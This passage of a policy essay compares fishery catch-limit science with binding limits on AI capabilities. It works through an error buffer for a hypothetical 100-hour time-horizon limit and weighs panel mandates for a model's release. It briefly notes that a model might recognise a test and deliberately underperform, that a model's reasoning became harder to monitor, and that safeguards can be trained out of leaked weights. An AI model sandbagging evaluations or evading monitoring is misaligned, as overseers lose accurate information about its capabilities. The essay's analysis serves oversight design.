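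Rare catastrophes provide no such feedback. In July 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that governments may get clear evidence too late to act on it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). An AI panel can study near misses, such as the break-ins during security tests that summer, but it would still have to set some limits before anyone had seen the harm they were meant to prevent.

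Errors are also harder to reverse in AI than in fisheries. After an overrun, a council can subtract the excess from next year's catch, and many depleted stocks have recovered over a decade or so, though the collapse of Canada's northern cod shows that some errors last much longer. An AI company can restrict or switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for the release of a dangerous model to be "blocked or reversed", which depends on this kind of control.

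Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that the model needs to work. Once a developer publishes them or someone steals them, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, train it further to remove its safeguards, and give copies to others. If the panel later finds a dangerous ability, it can order the developer to take down any file it published, but the copies will remain.

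A binding rule should therefore treat publishing a model's weights as a separate decision with a stricter limit. The panel would need to consider both what the model can do on the day of the test and what people might make it do after months of further training and with better tools. The stricter limit would hurt independent researchers and small companies, who rely on published weights.

### Slow change and many similar cases

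The Pacific fishery council increases its allowance for error each year, but the same increase would be far too small for AI. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

Testing already has trouble keeping pace with model releases. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of limited capacity, METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all. Legislation is even slower, since Congress can take several years to act, as Amodei pointed out in his June essay.

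Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, a limit based on tidy software tests could take effect long before models were equally capable at messy real work. A panel should therefore measure the rate of change separately for each ability it limits. Its findings should also expire after a few months or when the developer substantially upgrades the model, whichever comes first.

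The small number of models makes it hard to know how wrong a test might be. Fisheries scientists can check past assessments of hundreds of stocks to find out when their estimates tend to be too high. Fithian had 26 models. Some came from the same few companies, which reuse data and methods, so the 26 models probably provide less information than 26 unrelated ones would. An AI panel should start with a large allowance for error and reduce it only after its estimates have proved accurate.

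### Jurisdiction over all who matter

A country can protect many fish stocks by controlling its own waters, but not stocks that cross borders, as Europe's dispute over mackerel shows. AI is more like the stocks that cross borders. A country can stop a developer on its own territory from training or releasing a model, and it can keep a foreign company from selling one there, but it can't stop a foreign developer from training a model or publishing its weights.

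Voluntary promises cover more companies but are weak. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, as Koessler and colleagues describe, but each company could choose its own thresholds.

A country acting alone may achieve more in AI than in a shared fishery. If Norway leaves a tonne of mackerel in the sea, Icelandic boats can catch it, so Norway may lose income without helping the stock. If an American company holds back a dangerous model, nobody else can use that model unless they steal it. A foreign company may eventually build one like it, but in the meantime governments can prepare and software makers can fix the flaws it would have exploited. A national limit could therefore be worth having even if other countries set none, although much of its benefit would be temporary.

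### A buffer for a 100-hour limit

An invented example shows how these differences affect the fisheries formula. Suppose a legislature bars developers from using or releasing a model with a time horizon above 100 hours unless it has special safeguards. The panel's estimates have an uncertainty (σ) of 0.5, the figure the Pacific council uses for its best-studied stocks. The legislature accepts a 10% chance that a model the panel clears is actually over the limit.

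In a fishery, scientists are unsure where the overfishing limit is. Here the limit is known and the panel is unsure of the model's true horizon, but the formula is the same if the errors are lognormal:

action level = limit × exp(zσ) = 100 × exp(−1.28 × 0.5) ≈ 53 hours

So the panel should act when it measures a horizon of about 53 hours, assuming it can enforce the limit immediately. If enforcement comes 3.6 months after the test, the developer's best model may have doubled its horizon by then, so the panel would have to act at about 26 hours. Public models had already reached 27 hours by November 2026.

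A two-year delay between an assessment and a new catch limit may be tolerable for some fish. At METR's rate, an AI model's time horizon would rise about a hundredfold in two years, so the panel would have to act when the horizon was 31 minutes. The best models already had horizons of about an hour in March 2025.

| Tolerated chance of a breach | No delay | 3.6-month delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
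| 0.45 | 94 hours | 47 hours | 55 minutes |
| 0.10 | 53 hours | 26 hours | 31 minutes |
| 0.01 | 31 hours | 16 hours | 18 minutes |

Tightening the tolerance from a fishery council's 0.45 to a very strict 0.01 cuts the action level to a third, while a two-year delay cuts it to a hundredth. Designers of an AI panel should therefore worry at least as much about how quickly it can act as about how cautious its formula is.

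A σ of 0.5 is also optimistic. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies about 0.64, which would lower the action level from 53 hours to 44 before accounting for any delay. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined METR's estimates of how long people take to do the tasks and found that a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. If we treat that as one standard deviation, σ is about 0.83 and the action level is 34 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so researchers seem to know the horizons' growth rate better than their length.

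The panel can avoid most of the reduction for delay if the law prohibits developers from using or releasing a new model until the panel has tested it. A finished model's horizon doesn't double while it waits, although people may find better ways to use it. The ban also gives the developer a reason to help the panel finish quickly, since it would benefit from a slow test if it could carry on in the meantime.

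### What the example leaves out

The main omission is risk, which a time horizon doesn't measure. A model that can complete 100-hour accounting projects might be of little use to an attacker, while one with a much shorter horizon might supply the one piece of advice that a weapons maker lacked. Risk also depends on the model's safeguards, who has access to the model and how many copies are running, none of which affect the horizon.

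The success rate matters too. An attacker who can try a hundred times without getting caught may be satisfied with a model that succeeds once in twenty attempts, and could use it for tasks much longer than the model's time horizon.

Cotra also doubts that the measure still makes sense for tasks that take several weeks. People usually divide long projects into smaller parts, and AI agents might do the same. If they could do this perfectly, a team of agents that could each handle 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any length, even if no single agent had passed the 100-hour limit. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully but might work for many software projects. A panel would therefore have to test teams of agents as well as single ones.

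Testing near the limit would take a lot of expert time. If two experts each attempted 50 tasks that took 100 hours, they would need 10,000 hours in total, or about five years of full-time work for one person. The panel would probably have to use fewer tasks or guess how long they take, and either would increase σ. The formula also can't correct for a model that recognises the test and deliberately does badly, because it assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction.

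The hours in the example are therefore a poor basis for a law. The calculation is more useful for comparing designs, since it shows how much early warning a panel loses when its tests are imprecise or its decisions are slow.

### Four mandates for the GPT-6 Astra decision

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and released it two days later. A panel that only certified the model's abilities would probably have changed nothing, because OpenAI had already chosen the stricter rating. The harder decision was whether the safeguards were good enough for release. If the law had required a Critical model's safeguards to meet a set standard, with a scientific panel to assess them, the outcome would have depended on the panel's mandate.

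| Mandate | Who could have allowed release on 3 September | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding limit | Only the panel | A delay of weeks or months |
| Default limit with a published, time-limited override | The panel or a named official | Release if the official accepted the risk publicly |
| Comply or explain | OpenAI, after publishing its reasons | Release, much as happened |
| Pre-agreed rule | Nobody, unless Astra had passed the specified tests | Depends on the tests |

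Britain's AI Security Institute ran out of time to finish its tests before Astra's release. A panel with binding authority could not honestly have certified the safeguards in the same position, so Astra would have had to wait. Waiting for the institute's hardest network test would have delayed the release by 89 days, longer than OpenAI took to produce a successor. Even that test would not have shown whether the safeguards worked, because the institute had switched them off to measure what the models could do. A binding mandate would therefore need a deadline and tests designed for safeguards. In the United States, it would probably also need an official who could reverse the panel's decision.

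**Default limit with an override.** The limit would still have blocked the release by default, but a named official could have allowed it, for instance if companies needed Astra to find flaws in their own software. The official would have had to publish the reasons and an estimate of the added risk. A 90-day override would have run out on 2 December, the day after the institute published its results, so the official would have had much better evidence when deciding whether to renew it. But many customers would have depended on the model by then, making renewal difficult to refuse. If OpenAI had published Astra's weights, the expiry date would have had no practical effect.

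**Comply or explain.** The panel could have advised OpenAI to wait until outside testers had finished. OpenAI could then have published its reasons for disagreeing and released Astra on the same day. OpenAI did publish a long account of the model's risks, but this mandate would also have required it to answer the panel's specific objections, which might have embarrassed it into a short delay. OpenAI would still have judged whether its own answer was good enough.

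Under a pre-agreed rule, the panel would have applied tests and pass marks that lawmakers or regulators approved before Astra existed. It could have done this within days, and OpenAI would have known what to expect. However, the result could have depended on the choice of test. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well people could monitor Astra's written reasoning. On that evidence, a rule that no Critical model may be harder to monitor than its predecessor would have blocked Astra, while a rule that considered only whether the model refused harmful requests might have let it through. The rule's writers would have had to anticipate the monitoring problem, and developers could have trained their models to pass the tests.

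A legislature could combine these mandates. A pre-agreed rule suits abilities that a panel can test quickly, such as breaking into a specified network. A default limit with an override suits judgements about safeguards, where the evidence is often incomplete when the decision is made.

### Objections to a binding limit

One objection is that a cautious panel would stop many safe models. In the 100-hour example, a model measured at exactly 53 hours has a 90% chance of being under the limit. Experts can also overestimate danger. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted on average that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without it. A panel that relied on those predictions might have imposed strict limits because of an effect that the trial didn't find.

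Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm they do. A 10% tolerance makes sense if letting a dangerous model through is about nine times as bad as stopping a safe one, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. If the panel would only require two more weeks of testing, a false alarm does little harm, and the panel should act even when the chance of a breach is well below 10%. It should need stronger evidence to impose a permanent ban. A law could therefore set several action levels, with mild measures at the lowest and a halt at the highest.

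Limits can also delay benefits. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he expects AI to bring great advances in medicine and science. In cybersecurity, a model that helps an attacker find a flaw can also help a defender fix it. The panel can reduce these delays by allowing early access for hospitals, security teams and other vetted users, as OpenAI does with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. But a panel whose only job is to prevent harm has no reason to consider the patients who wait longer for a drug. The legislature should weigh those benefits when it chooses the limit, or assign that task to the official who holds the override.

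Amodei's other main reason is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. At METR's rate of progress, a developer that waited three months would forgo about a 1.8-fold increase in time horizon. A country six months ahead of its rivals would lose half its lead in one such wait and all of it in two, if its rivals didn't slow down. This is a serious objection to long or repeated delays, but a weaker one to a limit that applies only to models without adequate safeguards, because a developer could avoid the wait by preparing those safeguards earlier. Amodei wants speed limits at home along with export controls and cooperation with China, and he welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A legislature could also let the official use the override if there were published evidence that a rival was about to overtake.

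The shortage of independent experts may be the most immediate obstacle. METR can't measure every public model, and many people with the right skills work for AI companies or depend on them for access or money. Hong and colleagues received funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, which also had a representative on the trial's advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but outside scientists could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

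Congress faced a milder version of this shortage when it made fisheries scientists' recommendations binding, and it gave the councils until 2011 to set limits for every fishery. AI is changing too quickly for a five-year wait. A legislature could start with one or two abilities that existing experts can test well, and add others as the panel hires staff. Developers could pay for the panel through a fixed fee, which would let it offer competitive salaries. The law could deal with trade secrets by giving a second group of scientists access to the full evidence and requiring them to publish whether they agree with the panel. This second review would use even more of the few available experts, so the panel might have to reserve it for decisions to stop a model or to let one through despite a serious warning.
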